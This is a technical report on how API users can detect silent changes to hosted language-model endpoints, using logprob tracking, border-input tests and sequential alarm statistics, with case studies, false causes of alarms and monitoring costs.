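| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| **All** | **189** | **42.8** | **37** |

This is 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Two of the 37 changes may be duplicates, because they appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model.

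The researchers had no *ground truth*, meaning no independent record of when the services changed. In June and July 2025 they asked some of the providers about the changes they suspected by then. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. That makes the Nebius alarms more plausible but doesn't confirm any of them. The researchers also can't tell how many changes they missed. Their strict thresholds should have kept false alarms rare but made small shifts easier to miss, especially on endpoints that fluctuate a lot.

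Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, which Chauvin and colleagues find notable because users might expect such models to be more stable. But most of the tracking also involved open-weight models. OpenAI, xAI and Azure together account for about 11 of the 43 endpoint-years and three of the changes. If all their endpoints served closed models, closed models had roughly one suspected change per endpoint every four years, compared with about one a year for open-weight models, so the difference in tracking time does not explain the gap. However, three changes are too few for a reliable rate, and OpenAI's record of no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.4 a year.

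A host can change its service even when the model's weights are public. A user who needs stability can run the weights privately instead of depending on a host's choices of hardware, precision and software.

The cases also differ in importance. After the suspected change to DeepSeek-R1 at Crusoe, the most likely reply to "x" was a different token. At Chutes, the probabilities for one model stayed the same but were assigned to different tokens. Chauvin and colleagues attribute this to a superficial change in the tokenizer, the component that converts text to tokens and back.

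### Border inputs

Most APIs don't return logprobs, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) presents a method that needs only text. The method uses *border inputs*, prompts for which two or more tokens tie for the highest logit. At a temperature near zero, an endpoint almost always gives the same first token in reply to an ordinary prompt, but with a border input the first token varies among the tied tokens from one request to the next. A small change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then appears every time.

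The choice of temperature is crucial. Suppose only two tokens matter, the first has probability $p$, and an update changes the gap between their logits by a small amount $\delta$. The general formula that the researchers derive for the signal-to-noise ratio of a single reply then reduces to:

$$\text{SNR}^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{T^2}\;p(1-p)$$

The number of replies needed to detect the update is inversely proportional to this quantity. Lowering the temperature $T$ magnifies every difference between logits, which is why $T^2$ is in the denominator. If one token leads, lowering $T$ also concentrates the replies on that token, which pushes $p(1-p)$ towards zero.

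If the two tokens are tied, each has probability one half at every temperature, so the ratio is $\delta^2/4T^2$, which grows without limit as $T$ approaches zero. If the first token instead leads by a gap $g$, then $p(1-p)$ is roughly $e^{-g/T}$ at low temperatures. This shrinks much faster than $T^2$, so the ratio falls to zero.

The next table shows how an update that raises the first token's logit by 0.01 would change its probability:

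| Temperature | Tokens tied before the update | First token already ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% → 50.25% | 73.1% → 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 50% → 52.5% | 99.995% → 99.996% |
| 0.01 | 50% → 73.1% | 100% → 100% |
| 0.001 | 50% → 99.995% | 100% → 100% |

At a temperature of 1, a border input is barely more useful than any other prompt. At 0.001, a handful of replies to a border input would be enough to detect the update, while no practical number of replies to the other prompt would be.

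In exact arithmetic, two logits would almost never be equal. Chauvin and colleagues suggest that ties occur in practice because computers round the logits and because the server's calculations vary between requests. This variation makes long texts hard to compare, but it is useful here because it lets either of two nearly tied tokens get the higher logit. If a host removed the variation with software like that of Thinking Machines, the search for border inputs would probably find none at temperature zero. But replies at that temperature would then be repeatable, so the monitor could compare long texts directly.

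### Finding border inputs and testing for a change

The full method is called Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). It has two stages:

1. **Search.** The monitor tries many prompts, each about one token long, and sends each one three times at the lowest temperature the API allows. It keeps any prompt that produces more than one first token. It then sends each of these prompts another 50 times to learn which tokens to expect.
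2. **Detection.** At regular intervals, the monitor sends the border inputs a few more times and compares the new tokens with the stored ones.

Trying each prompt three times balances the chance of detecting a tie against the number of requests. If two tokens are equally likely, two tries reveal the tie half the time and three reveal it three-quarters of the time, but extra tries are wasted on the many prompts without a tie. If 1% of prompts are border inputs, finding one takes about 400 requests with either two or three tries per prompt and about 456 with four. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that three tries are best unless more than 75% of prompts are border inputs. In their laboratory tests, 0.5% to 6% of prompts were border inputs, depending on the model.

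The simplest way to compare the samples is a *support test*, which reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. If two tokens are tied and equally likely, a sample of $n$ replies shows only one of them with probability $2^{1-n}$. With 50 stored replies and ten new ones, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most $2^{-49} + 2^{-9}$, or about 0.2%. If the tie breaks and one of the two tokens stops appearing, the test misses the change only if that token was also absent from all 50 stored replies, which is very unlikely.

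Three new replies per prompt are too few for the support test, because all three will show the same token a quarter of the time even if the tie is intact. With five border inputs, at least one would give a false alarm in 76% of checks.

Chauvin and colleagues used five border inputs with three new replies each, but they replaced the support test with one based on the *total variation distance*. For two tokens, this distance is the difference between a token's share of the old replies and its share of the new ones. They averaged it over the five inputs. If each pair of tokens is evenly tied, the average is about 0.25 when nothing has changed and 0.5 when every tie has broken.

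This version of B3IT was tested on TinyChange with nine models and a wider range of changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9, close to that of logprob tracking, with 15 one-token requests per check. The next-best text-based method, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at about 30 times the cost. B3IT still had an AUC of 0.87 when the only change to the model was fine-tuning on a single example. It worked better with ten replies to each of five border inputs than with 50 replies to one.

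### How many endpoints have border inputs?

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 OpenRouter endpoints from 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints after trying 1,000 prompts on each, and on 76% after 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included endpoints that reply only after some reasoning. Even then, only 69% of endpoints had the five border inputs the method normally uses.

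The search covered only endpoints with an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the results may not hold for the most expensive models. A separate search of 93 endpoints did find border inputs on Anthropic's endpoint for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's for GPT-4o.

How often border inputs occur seems to depend on the host as well as the model. DeepInfra's endpoint for DeepSeek-V3.2 yielded 157 border inputs in 999 requests, while DeepSeek's own endpoint for the same model yielded none in 6,000. A prompt that is a border input at one host is still more likely to be one at another host of the same model, with odds 2.4 times those of other prompts. Across different models, the odds are only 1.07 times as high.

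An operator therefore has to search each endpoint separately. Leshin and colleagues point out that a change can also move the ties, which may make a new search necessary. Their Stability Monitor uses the same prompts everywhere, but it needs 800 requests per fingerprint, compared with B3IT's 15 per check.

The theory also doesn't fully describe how real endpoints behave at temperature zero. As the temperature falls, the number of requests needed to find a border input approaches a limit, but at exactly zero it jumps to a different value. In *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, a summary for general readers, Chauvin describes the jump as a mystery that might involve special rules for temperature zero. The 50 stored replies to each border input reduce the practical risk because they show how the endpoint behaves at the chosen setting.

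### A 23-day trial

Of the 93 endpoints in the separate search, 53 had at least one border input. Chauvin and colleagues checked these 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days in early 2026. They counted a change only if the average distance rose above a threshold and stayed there for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition.

Together AI's public changelog supports one of the eight. According to the changelog, on 29 January the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model with twice as many parameters. Together announced the redirect with a date, so it wasn't a silent update in the strict sense.

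Two other changes affected DeepSeek-V3-0324 at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. Together had redirected its version of that model to DeepSeek-V3.1 on 23 January, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest that the other two hosts may have made a similar swap, though Together's changelog is weak evidence of what other companies did. The remaining five changes have no outside explanation.

Eight changes in 23 days would be about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The higher rate doesn't show that services became less stable, because the two studies covered different endpoints and used different thresholds, and eight changes in such a short period may not be typical.

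### Where these methods fail

Often, neither method can be used on the newest reasoning models. In 2025, 23% of reachable OpenRouter endpoints returned logprobs, including those for GPT-4.1 and all the available xAI models. But according to *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the company's API rejects requests for logprobs from most GPT-5 models because they are reasoning models. GPT-5.1 still returned some.

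Border inputs need a low temperature, which many of these models don't allow. A user in another forum thread, *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, found that GPT-5-nano accepted only the default value of 1. According to OpenRouter (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting. For such models, an operator can use multiple-choice questions like those of Miao and colleagues. These work without logprobs or a low temperature but need 250 requests per check.

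**Hidden reasoning.** A reasoning model's first token is part of its reasoning. If the API shows the reasoning, B3IT can use that token. But Amazon Bedrock hides the reasoning of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, so B3IT couldn't monitor either of the two endpoints there. Some APIs also require a minimum output length, so the monitor has to pay for tokens it doesn't use.

Some changes may not affect the first token. For example, a provider could shorten replies at busy times by making the token that ends a reply more likely. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare because most updates alter the model's weights. But a provider can also change its safety classifiers or its handling of tool calls without affecting the reply to "x". If it routes long or difficult requests to another model, one-letter prompts may never reach that model.

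In 2025, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went undetected for weeks. If a similar fault affected requests at random, only two or three of the 15 requests in a B3IT check would encounter it. The average distance would barely change, so the monitor would have to combine results from many checks to detect it.

Both methods also raise alarms for harmless changes, such as new hardware or the tokenizer change at Chutes. Chauvin and colleagues argue that providers should disclose these changes too, because any systematic shift in the replies can make research harder to reproduce. A company that depends on an endpoint has reason to run its fixed prompt suite as soon as a one-token test raises an alarm.

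## How is a real change told from noise when testing never stops?

A one-token test is cheap enough to run every hour, but every run can raise a false alarm. A 5% threshold is reasonable for a single comparison, but an operator who applies it daily to one unchanged endpoint should expect about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) and has a more than 50% chance of at least one within two weeks. At the same threshold, hourly tests of 189 unchanged endpoints would produce about 83,000 false alarms a year.

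Many monitors compare rolling windows, so each comparison shares most of its data with the one before. This overlap doesn't change the expected number of false alarms, but it makes them arrive in runs, which look like a lasting change. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) repeated a standard test at the 5% threshold on a rolling window each time a new observation arrived. The test raised a false alarm on 75% of the data streams that never changed. In streams that did change, 16 of 60 detections came before the change.

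### Stricter thresholds

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which lowers the p-value threshold in proportion to the number of tests. To average one false alarm a year across 189 endpoints tested hourly, an operator needs a threshold of about 1 in 1.7 million. A difference then has to reach about 5 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96, and detecting a given drop with 80% power takes about 4.3 times as many runs. With ten replies per period, the lowest p-value a permutation test can give is about 1 in 92,000, so the monitor would need at least 13 replies per period to reach the threshold.

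*False-discovery control* is less strict. It limits the share of reported changes that are false, rather than the chance of any false report. Suppose an operator tests 189 endpoints once a week and accepts a share of 10%. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $k$-th with $0.10 \times k/189$. If the four smallest are 0.0001, 0.0004, 0.0012 and 0.0030, their limits are 0.0005, 0.0011, 0.0016 and 0.0021. The operator reports the first three as changes, assuming no later p-value falls below its own limit. With a Bonferroni correction at 10%, the operator would report only the first two.

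This works well for occasional rounds of tests on many endpoints. But in a round where nothing has changed, every reported change is false, and about 10% of such rounds will contain at least one. If nothing changed all year, weekly testing would produce about five rounds with false reports, and hourly testing would produce about 876.

### CUSUM charts

Both corrections apply to each check separately, so they don't use the combined evidence from a long series of slightly low scores. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up that evidence across checks. The statistician E. S. Page introduced the method in a 1954 paper, and *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring language models as a case of the problem he addressed.

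For a daily benchmark score $x_t$ with baseline $b$, the chart tracks

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + (b - x_t) - k\right)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. The allowance $k$ makes the sum fall back towards zero while the endpoint is unchanged. Operators usually set it to half the drop they most want to detect.

Take a tracker with 50 tasks a day, a baseline of 56% and a standard error of seven points. To look for a seven-point drop, the operator sets $k$ to 3.5 and $h$ to 28, which is four standard errors. In these invented scores, the assistant gets worse after day 3:

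| Day | Score (%) | Shortfall minus 3.5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 | −5.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 52 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 60 | −7.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 48 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| 6 | 44 | 8.5 | 15.5 |
| 7 | 54 | −1.5 | 14.0 |
| 8 | 46 | 6.5 | 20.5 |
| 9 | 50 | 2.5 | 23.0 |
| 10 | 46 | 6.5 | 29.5 (alarm) |

No single score falls below the one-day threshold of about 42%, but the sum passes 28 on day 10. The sum was last at zero on day 3, which suggests that the change happened around then.

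A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but slower detection. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) uses two standard measures of this trade-off. The *average run length* is the average time to a false alarm if nothing changes, and the *expected detection delay* is the average time from a real change to the alarm. The next table gives approximate values in days for the same tracker, assuming independent daily scores and an exactly known baseline. The last row is for a test that uses each day's score alone, with its threshold set to give as many false alarms as the 28-point chart.

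| Rule | Run length | Delay, 14-point drop | Delay, 7-point drop | Delay, 4-point drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM, limit 21 | 120 | 3 | 6 | 14 |
| CUSUM, limit 28 | 340 | 3 | 8 | 21 |
| CUSUM, limit 35 | 930 | 4 | 10 | 29 |
| One-day drop of 19 points | 340 | 4 | 25 | 68 |

The chart detects a lasting seven-point drop about three times as fast as the one-day test. The one-day test is slightly faster at detecting a 28-point drop, so it makes sense to run both.

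CUSUM charts are sensitive to baseline errors because the same error enters the sum every day. A baseline measured over two weeks can easily be two points too high, which cuts the run length of the 28-point chart from 340 days to about 65.

### E-values

An *e-value* measures evidence of change, which a monitor can accumulate and check at any time. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) defines it as a nonnegative number that, if nothing has changed, averages at most 1 given everything observed before. The monitor multiplies successive e-values together. By Ville's inequality, the product for an unchanged endpoint has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often anyone checks, and at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100.

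For example, suppose an endpoint normally answers "blue" to the colour prompt 60% of the time, and the monitor bets a stake of 1 that the share has fallen to 45%. Each "blue" multiplies the stake by 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and each other reply multiplies it by 0.55/0.40 = 1.375. If the share is still 60%, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 1.375 = 1, so the bet has no expected profit. After ten replies, the stake is about 0.64 if six were "blue" and 2.1 if four were. If the share really is 45%, the stake typically reaches 20 after about 66 replies and 100 after about 101.

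In Stability Monitor, Leshin and colleagues turn the p-value of each new fingerprint into evidence of this kind. They don't give their formula, but a common one is $e = 1/(2\sqrt{p})$. With this formula, p-values of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.04 become 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5, and their product of 22 exceeds the limit of 20. None of the three p-values would be significant after a Bonferroni correction for three tests. By accumulating evidence this way, the system could detect the small temperature change after 18 fingerprints.

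Stability Monitor compares every fingerprint with the same baseline. If that baseline was unusual, the later p-values would all tend to be low, and multiplying them would overstate the evidence of a change. Leshin and colleagues don't explain how they allow for this.

A simple product also reacts slowly after a long quiet period. In the colour example, 1,000 replies from an unchanged endpoint typically shrink the stake to about $10^{-20}$. If the endpoint then changed, the monitor would need about 990 more replies just to get back to 1. An *e-detector* avoids this by starting a new bet at every check and adding up all the stakes:

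$$M_t = (1 + M_{t-1})\, e_t$$

If the alarm limit is 365, the average run length is at least 365 checks. A limit of 1.7 million would produce about one false alarm a year across 189 endpoints checked hourly. Because the stakes grow exponentially after a change, reaching this higher limit takes only about 2.4 times as much evidence.

These guarantees assume that the operator knows how the unchanged endpoint behaves, such as its 60% rate of answering blue. In practice, the operator has to estimate this from a sample. Zhou and colleagues prove that their version controls false alarms as the sample grows, and in their experiments 30 examples were enough. Those experiments monitored streams of real text and images rather than repeated test prompts, so an operator should check the false-alarm rate on the endpoint's own data.

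Li compared an e-value method with a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, on a small real change in how a language model graded replies. The e-value method detected the change in all 60 runs. The Page–Hinkley detector stayed within its false-alarm limit but detected the change only 8% of the time. Li designed the e-value method and tested it here on one kind of data, so the result doesn't show that e-values are generally faster.

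### Alarm rules in the field studies

Neither of the two field studies of one-token tests used CUSUM or e-values. In the logprob study, Chauvin and colleagues calculated the difference between two adjacent windows of 24 hourly replies and kept a running mean and standard deviation of that difference over 100 checks. They reported a change only if the latest value was at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and above 1.0.

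These conditions are very strict. Hourly tests at a 5% threshold would have produced about 19,000 false alarms over the 43 endpoint-years of the study, which reported 37 changes. But a value of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The laboratory tests detected much smaller shifts, so their sensitivity doesn't apply to the field results.

The rule can also miss a gradual change, however large. If the logprobs moved by 3.0 in total over 30 days, two adjacent one-day windows would differ by only about 0.1. A short fault is hard to detect because the window's average also includes normal hours. A six-hour fault fills only a quarter of a one-day window, so the logprobs would have to shift by 4.0 during the fault to move the average by 1.0. A recent change can also inflate the running standard deviation, which hides a second change soon afterwards.

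For the border-input method B3IT, Chauvin and colleagues instead required a change to persist. The average distance from the stored replies had to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four more. If false alarms on different days were independent and each had a 5% chance, the chance of four in a row would be about 1 in 160,000. The rule delays detection by about four days and reduces the power to detect real changes. A daily check that detects a change 80% of the time would detect it four days in a row only 41% of the time.

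B3IT's rule detects gradual changes better because it compares all new replies with the same stored ones. But it misses any change that lasts less than four days, such as the two-day harness fault in Claude Code in January 2026. It would also miss a change near the start or end of the 23-day trial, or an update that rolls out slowly across a host's machines and makes the distance repeatedly cross 0.5. An operator can catch more changes by comparing each new sample with both a fixed baseline and a recent one.

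### False causes

A real shift in the results can come from something other than the endpoint, and no threshold protects against that. The operator's own software is an obvious possible cause, because a new version of a test library or agent framework can alter prompts, tool calls or scoring. The operator should pin every version and, before an upgrade, run the old and new software side by side.

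Even with fixed software, the prompt may change overnight, because many open-weight models come with a template that inserts today's date into the system prompt. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) tested six such models on four benchmarks, changing only this date. Moving the date by one day switched a median of 4.3% of items between right and wrong, about as many as changing the batch size did. Between two random dates from 2024 to 2026, 6.6% of items switched, but the overall score moved by only about two points because most switches cancelled out. A monitor that counts changed items is therefore more exposed to this noise than one that tracks the average score. None of the eleven evaluation tools the paper examined fixes the date by default.

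An operator who controls the template can fix the date in it, but a provider may still add a date on its servers. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1 for a week in December 2025 and found that its score on the science benchmark GPQA varied by up to 4% between days, while two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. They attribute the variation to the date, but they couldn't hold OpenAI's date constant, so they couldn't rule out a daily change in the service.

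**Failed requests** can look like wrong answers. If an assistant passes 56% of its tasks and a rate limit stops 5 of the 50 runs, counting those five as failures lowers the expected score to about 50%. In the B3IT trial, the monitor waited and tried again after a rate-limit error. The operator should record any remaining errors separately and publish how many there were. A change in the API's request rules can also cause a false alarm. On 24 September 2025, GPT-4.1 endpoints on OpenRouter began rejecting requests for fewer than 16 tokens of output. A one-token monitor that stored the error message as a reply would have falsely reported a new model.

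Server load varies with the time of day, so a daily test should compare replies from the same hours. Each window in the logprob study contains 24 hourly replies and so covers a full day, which largely removes this effect.

A hosted grader may change too. To detect this, Li uses an *anchor set*, a fixed collection of replies scored by people. The current grader rescores these replies at regular intervals, and a change in the endpoint can't affect them. If the grader's scores on the anchor set shift before the main alarm or soon after it, the method attributes the alarm to the grader. When Li replaced the grader with another version, the method never attributed an alarm to the monitored system. After a change to the grading instructions, it was right in 110 of 120 runs on one dataset and all 240 on another. The operator has to rescore the anchors often enough to detect a shift in time.

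A moved alias is a real change, but the provider may have announced it, so the operator should check the changelog before accusing anyone.

### Control endpoints

A control can reveal false alarms from causes nobody anticipated. The best control is an open-weight model that the operator runs on its own machine, with fixed weights, software, settings and date. It receives the same prompts at the same times through the same harness, and the same grader scores its replies. If the control's score falls along with the endpoint's, the fault is probably in the shared pipeline.

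Every change reported on the control is a false alarm, so the control also measures the false-alarm rate of the whole system. The measured rate will be too low if the control runs on a machine with little other traffic, because a commercial server handles many requests at once. Adding simulated traffic, as Chauvin and colleagues did in their laboratory tests, makes the comparison fairer. The control's tasks should also be moderately difficult for it.

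For an open-weight model, testing the same model at a second host is also useful. Stability Monitor divides each host's distance from the others by the median host's distance, so a host with a ratio of 2 is twice as far from the others as the median host is.

| Monitored endpoint | Same model, second host | Self-hosted control | Likeliest location of the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stable | Stable | The monitored endpoint |
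| Changes | Changes | Stable | Something the hosts share, such as a gateway or a new release of the model |
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The operator's pipeline |
| Stable | Stable | Changes | The control machine |

A self-hosted control doesn't share the provider's rate limits, network route or inserted date, so a stable control doesn't rule these out.

### The "winter break" claim

In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* quotes OpenAI's 8 December statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November. Some users suggested that the model had learned from human writing to do less work in December.

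Rob Lynch, a product manager at a legal data company, tested this idea on GPT-4 Turbo through the API. He sent the same programming task with two system prompts, one saying it was May and the other saying it was December. According to his post, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted, the replies' average length was 4,298 for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 replies for each month. A t-test gave a p-value below 0.00000023.

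CIO Dive reported that some users had trouble reproducing the effect, but a small failed replication is weak evidence against it. Lynch's figures imply that a replication would need about 140 replies per month to have an 80% chance of detecting the same effect.

Chance variation between replies is unlikely to explain such a small p-value. But Lynch's 954 replies came from only two system prompts, so his test could show that these two prompts gave different lengths, not that December prompts in general give shorter replies. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues later tested nine other models with every date in 2024. Scores varied with the date, but they found no consistent trend over the year, and a date that helped one model was as likely as not to hurt another. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, not length, so they didn't test Lynch's claim directly. But if any two dates can give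 different results, a difference between one date in May and one in December is weak evidence of a seasonal effect.

If Lynch sent all the May requests first, a change in server conditions could also have caused the difference between the groups. Alternating the two prompts would have prevented this. Even if the effect was real, replies that were 5% shorter would hardly explain complaints that ChatGPT was refusing tasks. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the hypothesis "not proven", which is still fair.

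### What to do after an alarm

1. **Save the evidence and rerun the test.** The operator should store the full replies, settings, error codes and returned model names, then collect a new sample. The sample that raised the alarm can't count again, because it stood out for being unusual. One independent rerun at a 5% threshold would cut the 18 false alarms a year from daily testing to about one. If the rerun finds nothing, the first result may still reflect a brief fault, so the operator should record it as unconfirmed.
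2. **Check the controls.** This means looking at the self-hosted model, rescoring stored replies, and comparing error rates, software versions and dates before and after the alarm. The provider's changelog may already explain the change.
3. **Localise the layer.** A second host can show whether the change is specific to one provider, and testing the product alongside the API can separate the harness from the model. The number of input tokens that the API reports is another clue. If it rises for an identical prompt, the provider may have added a system prompt or changed the tokenizer. Longer reasoning or more replies that hit the length cap point to the reasoning budget, and new stop codes for filtered content point to a safety classifier.
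4. **Run the scored suite.** The operator compares the results item by item with those from before the alarm, using enough runs to detect a drop that would matter to users. If the scores hold up, the accurate report is that the endpoint changed between two dates and that the suite found no loss larger than a stated size.

Once the new behaviour has settled, the operator stores a new baseline and, for B3IT, searches for new border inputs. The old baseline is worth keeping because a later return to it would suggest that the provider had reversed the change.

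## How often should a monitor sample, and what does it cost?

Monitoring one endpoint for a year can cost from 14 cents to more than $50,000, depending mainly on how many tokens each check uses and how often it runs. The table gives published figures. Those for logprob tracking, Model Equality Testing, the algebra questions and DailyBench come from Chauvin and colleagues, and those for B3IT come from their later border-input study. MarginLab's operator estimated its own costs.

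| Method | Cost | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Logprob tracking | $0.14 a year | One request an hour; $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, given as GPT-4.1's prices |
| B3IT, laboratory | About $2.20 a year | 15 requests an hour; GPT-4.1 prices |
| B3IT, commercial endpoints | $0.52 a year | 15 requests an hour; average prices of $0.38 and $1.20 |
| Model Equality Testing | $146 a year | One reply to each of 25 prompts an hour; $3 and $12 |
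| 100 MMLU algebra questions | $332 a year | One reply to each question an hour; $3 and $12 |
| DailyBench | About $5 a day | Five models, four runs a day each; stopped after 40 days because of the cost |
| MarginLab | $100–$150 a day | 50 coding tasks a day with Claude Opus 4.5 at API prices |

### Why the figures are hard to compare

The figures for logprob tracking, Model Equality Testing and the algebra questions cover one reply per prompt an hour, but the laboratory tests of these methods used ten per sample. Collecting ten replies every hour would raise these costs to about $1.40, $1,460 and $3,320 a year. The B3IT figure already covers a full check of 15 requests. It is 16 times the figure for logprob tracking, although a single request costs about the same with either method, less than two thousandths of a cent.

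The same method can also cost different amounts in different studies. Model Equality Testing costs $146 a year in the logprob study, but a version at temperature zero costs $67 in the border-input study and scored higher there. The two studies used different sets of models, changes and sample sizes, so their results don't show which version is better value.

B3IT's $0.52 is low because the endpoints were cheap. It is a calculated cost for hourly checks, since the trial checked the endpoints only once a day. The figure is consistent with about seven input tokens per request, although the prompts are only about one token long. The extra tokens are probably the template text around the prompt, which many endpoints also charge for. With the same overhead, the laboratory figure of $2.20 would be about $4.40. Setup, including the search for border inputs, cost less than half a cent per endpoint.

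DailyBench, a public tracker, spent $5 a day on 20 runs, or 25 cents per run. Its annual rate was $365 per model. That would be a small expense for a company, but the cost led DailyBench to stop after it had spent about $200 in total.

MarginLab's estimate works out to $2 to $3 per task, or $36,500 to $55,000 a year. Its operator avoided this cost by using a $200-a-month subscription, at most about a fifteenth of the price. But a subscription has usage caps, which the provider can change, and it covers the product rather than the raw API. An operator could also ask model developers for free credits. In the Hacker News thread about MarginLab, a co-author of SWE-bench said that developers usually agree only once a benchmark is popular, which doesn't help a new tracker.

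### Reasoning models and agent tasks

GPT-4.1 answers without reasoning first, so a short test costs less on it than on many newer models. In the border-input study, several endpoints for the open-weight model Qwen3-32B returned text only when the request allowed at least 256 tokens of reasoning. At $12 per million output tokens, that minimum would raise the cost of hourly B3IT checks from $2.20 to about $400 a year. Each check would also yield more data, because the monitor could compare the whole reasoning trace instead of just the first word.

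Longer reasoning also raises the cost of scored tests. If a model reasons for 1,000 tokens before answering each algebra question, the hourly test costs about $10,800 a year instead of $332. A minimum output length adds less to the cost. With the 16-token minimum that took effect on OpenRouter's GPT-4.1 endpoints in 2025, hourly logprob tracking would cost up to $1.70 a year.

Agent tasks cost far more because the model works through many steps, reading files and calling tools. *Claude Code*, a results page from Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, lists the cost of running CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on reproducing published research. One run through Claude Code cost $65.58 with Sonnet 4, $87.16 with Opus 4.5 and $331.79 with Opus 4.1. A daily run with Opus 4.5 would cost about $32,000 a year. A more expensive run doesn't necessarily mean a stronger model, since Opus 4.5 scored 78% and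 Opus 4.1 scored 42%.

These are 2025 models, and an operator can't work out the cost of a newer one from its token price alone. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* argues that cost per task matters more than cost per token. Its example is Anthropic's Mythos, which may cost five times as much per token as Opus but can solve the same problem with fewer tokens. A newer model can also use more tokens, and Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes Opus 4.7 as wordier than its predecessor, which makes it more expensive to run at the same token price. A one-token canary doesn't benefit from a model's efficiency on long tasks, so a fivefold increase in token price would raise its cost by the same factor, but only from $2.20 to $11 a year.

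The safest way to budget for an agent benchmark is to run a few tasks, check the bill and repeat this after each release.

### Frequency and detection delay

If a single check can detect a change, the interval between checks should be no longer than the shortest change the operator wants to catch. Daily checks would miss a two-hour fault 11 times out of 12, while hourly checks would sample it twice. For a lasting change, the average wait until the next check is half the interval, which is 12 hours with daily checks and 30 minutes with hourly ones.

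Many alarm rules need several checks, which delays detection. B3IT's field rule required a change to persist for four daily checks. Four hourly checks would confirm a change in about three and a half hours on average, but a brief spike in server load could then cause a false alarm.

The logprob study sent requests every hour but compared averages over 24 replies. A lasting shift of 2.0 in the logprobs would take about 12 hours to move the average by 1.0, the minimum for an alarm. A shift of exactly 1.0 would take a full day.

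Running a canary more often costs little. Running B3IT every ten minutes would cost about $13 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, so false alarms and rate limits restrict the frequency more than money does. With a scored benchmark, cost is the main limit. The runs needed to detect a drop must all happen while the fault lasts, so detecting a fault that lasts half as long takes twice as many runs a day, and detecting one that causes half the drop takes four times as many.

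### A four-day fault

In April 2026, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude Code and removed it four days later. Anthropic found that the instruction lowered the score on one evaluation by about 3 points. A tracker that runs 50 tasks a day would collect 200 runs during a four-day fault. At a pass rate of 56%, the 95% confidence interval for those runs is about ±7 points, more than twice the size of the drop.

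Even if the operator tested exactly those four days against a perfectly known baseline, the result would be significant only about 14% of the time. A weekly average would do worse because it would include three normal days, reducing the expected drop to 1.7 points against a band of 5.2. In a four-week average, the drop would be 0.4 points. A daily benchmark of this size will usually miss the fault, however the operator groups the days.

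To detect the fault 80% of the time, the tracker would need about 2,150 runs in four days, or about 540 a day. At MarginLab's $2 to $3 per task, this would cost $4,300 to $6,400. But nobody knows when a fault will occur, so the tracker would have to run at this rate all year, at a cost of roughly $390,000 to $590,000. Comparing results task by task might halve the number of runs, but the test would still be too expensive for most operators.

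Other measurements might reveal such a fault sooner. The April instruction limited the length of Claude's messages, so a tracker that recorded message length could have detected a change even if the pass rate was too noisy to show one. Detecting the change would have been harder for Opus 4.7, which came out on the day Anthropic added the instruction and so had no earlier baseline in Claude Code.

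### Faults that affect only some requests

A fault may also affect only some of the servers behind an endpoint. If it affects a share $q$ of requests, the probability that at least one of $k$ independent requests encounters it is:

$$P = 1-(1-q)^k$$

The shares in the next table come from Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) and refer to a routing fault that affected Claude Sonnet 4.

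| Where and when | Share of requests | Chance with 3 requests | Chance with 20 requests | Requests for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's service, worst hour | 16% | 41% | 97% | 18 |
| Anthropic's service, at first | 0.8% | 2.4% | 15% | 373 |
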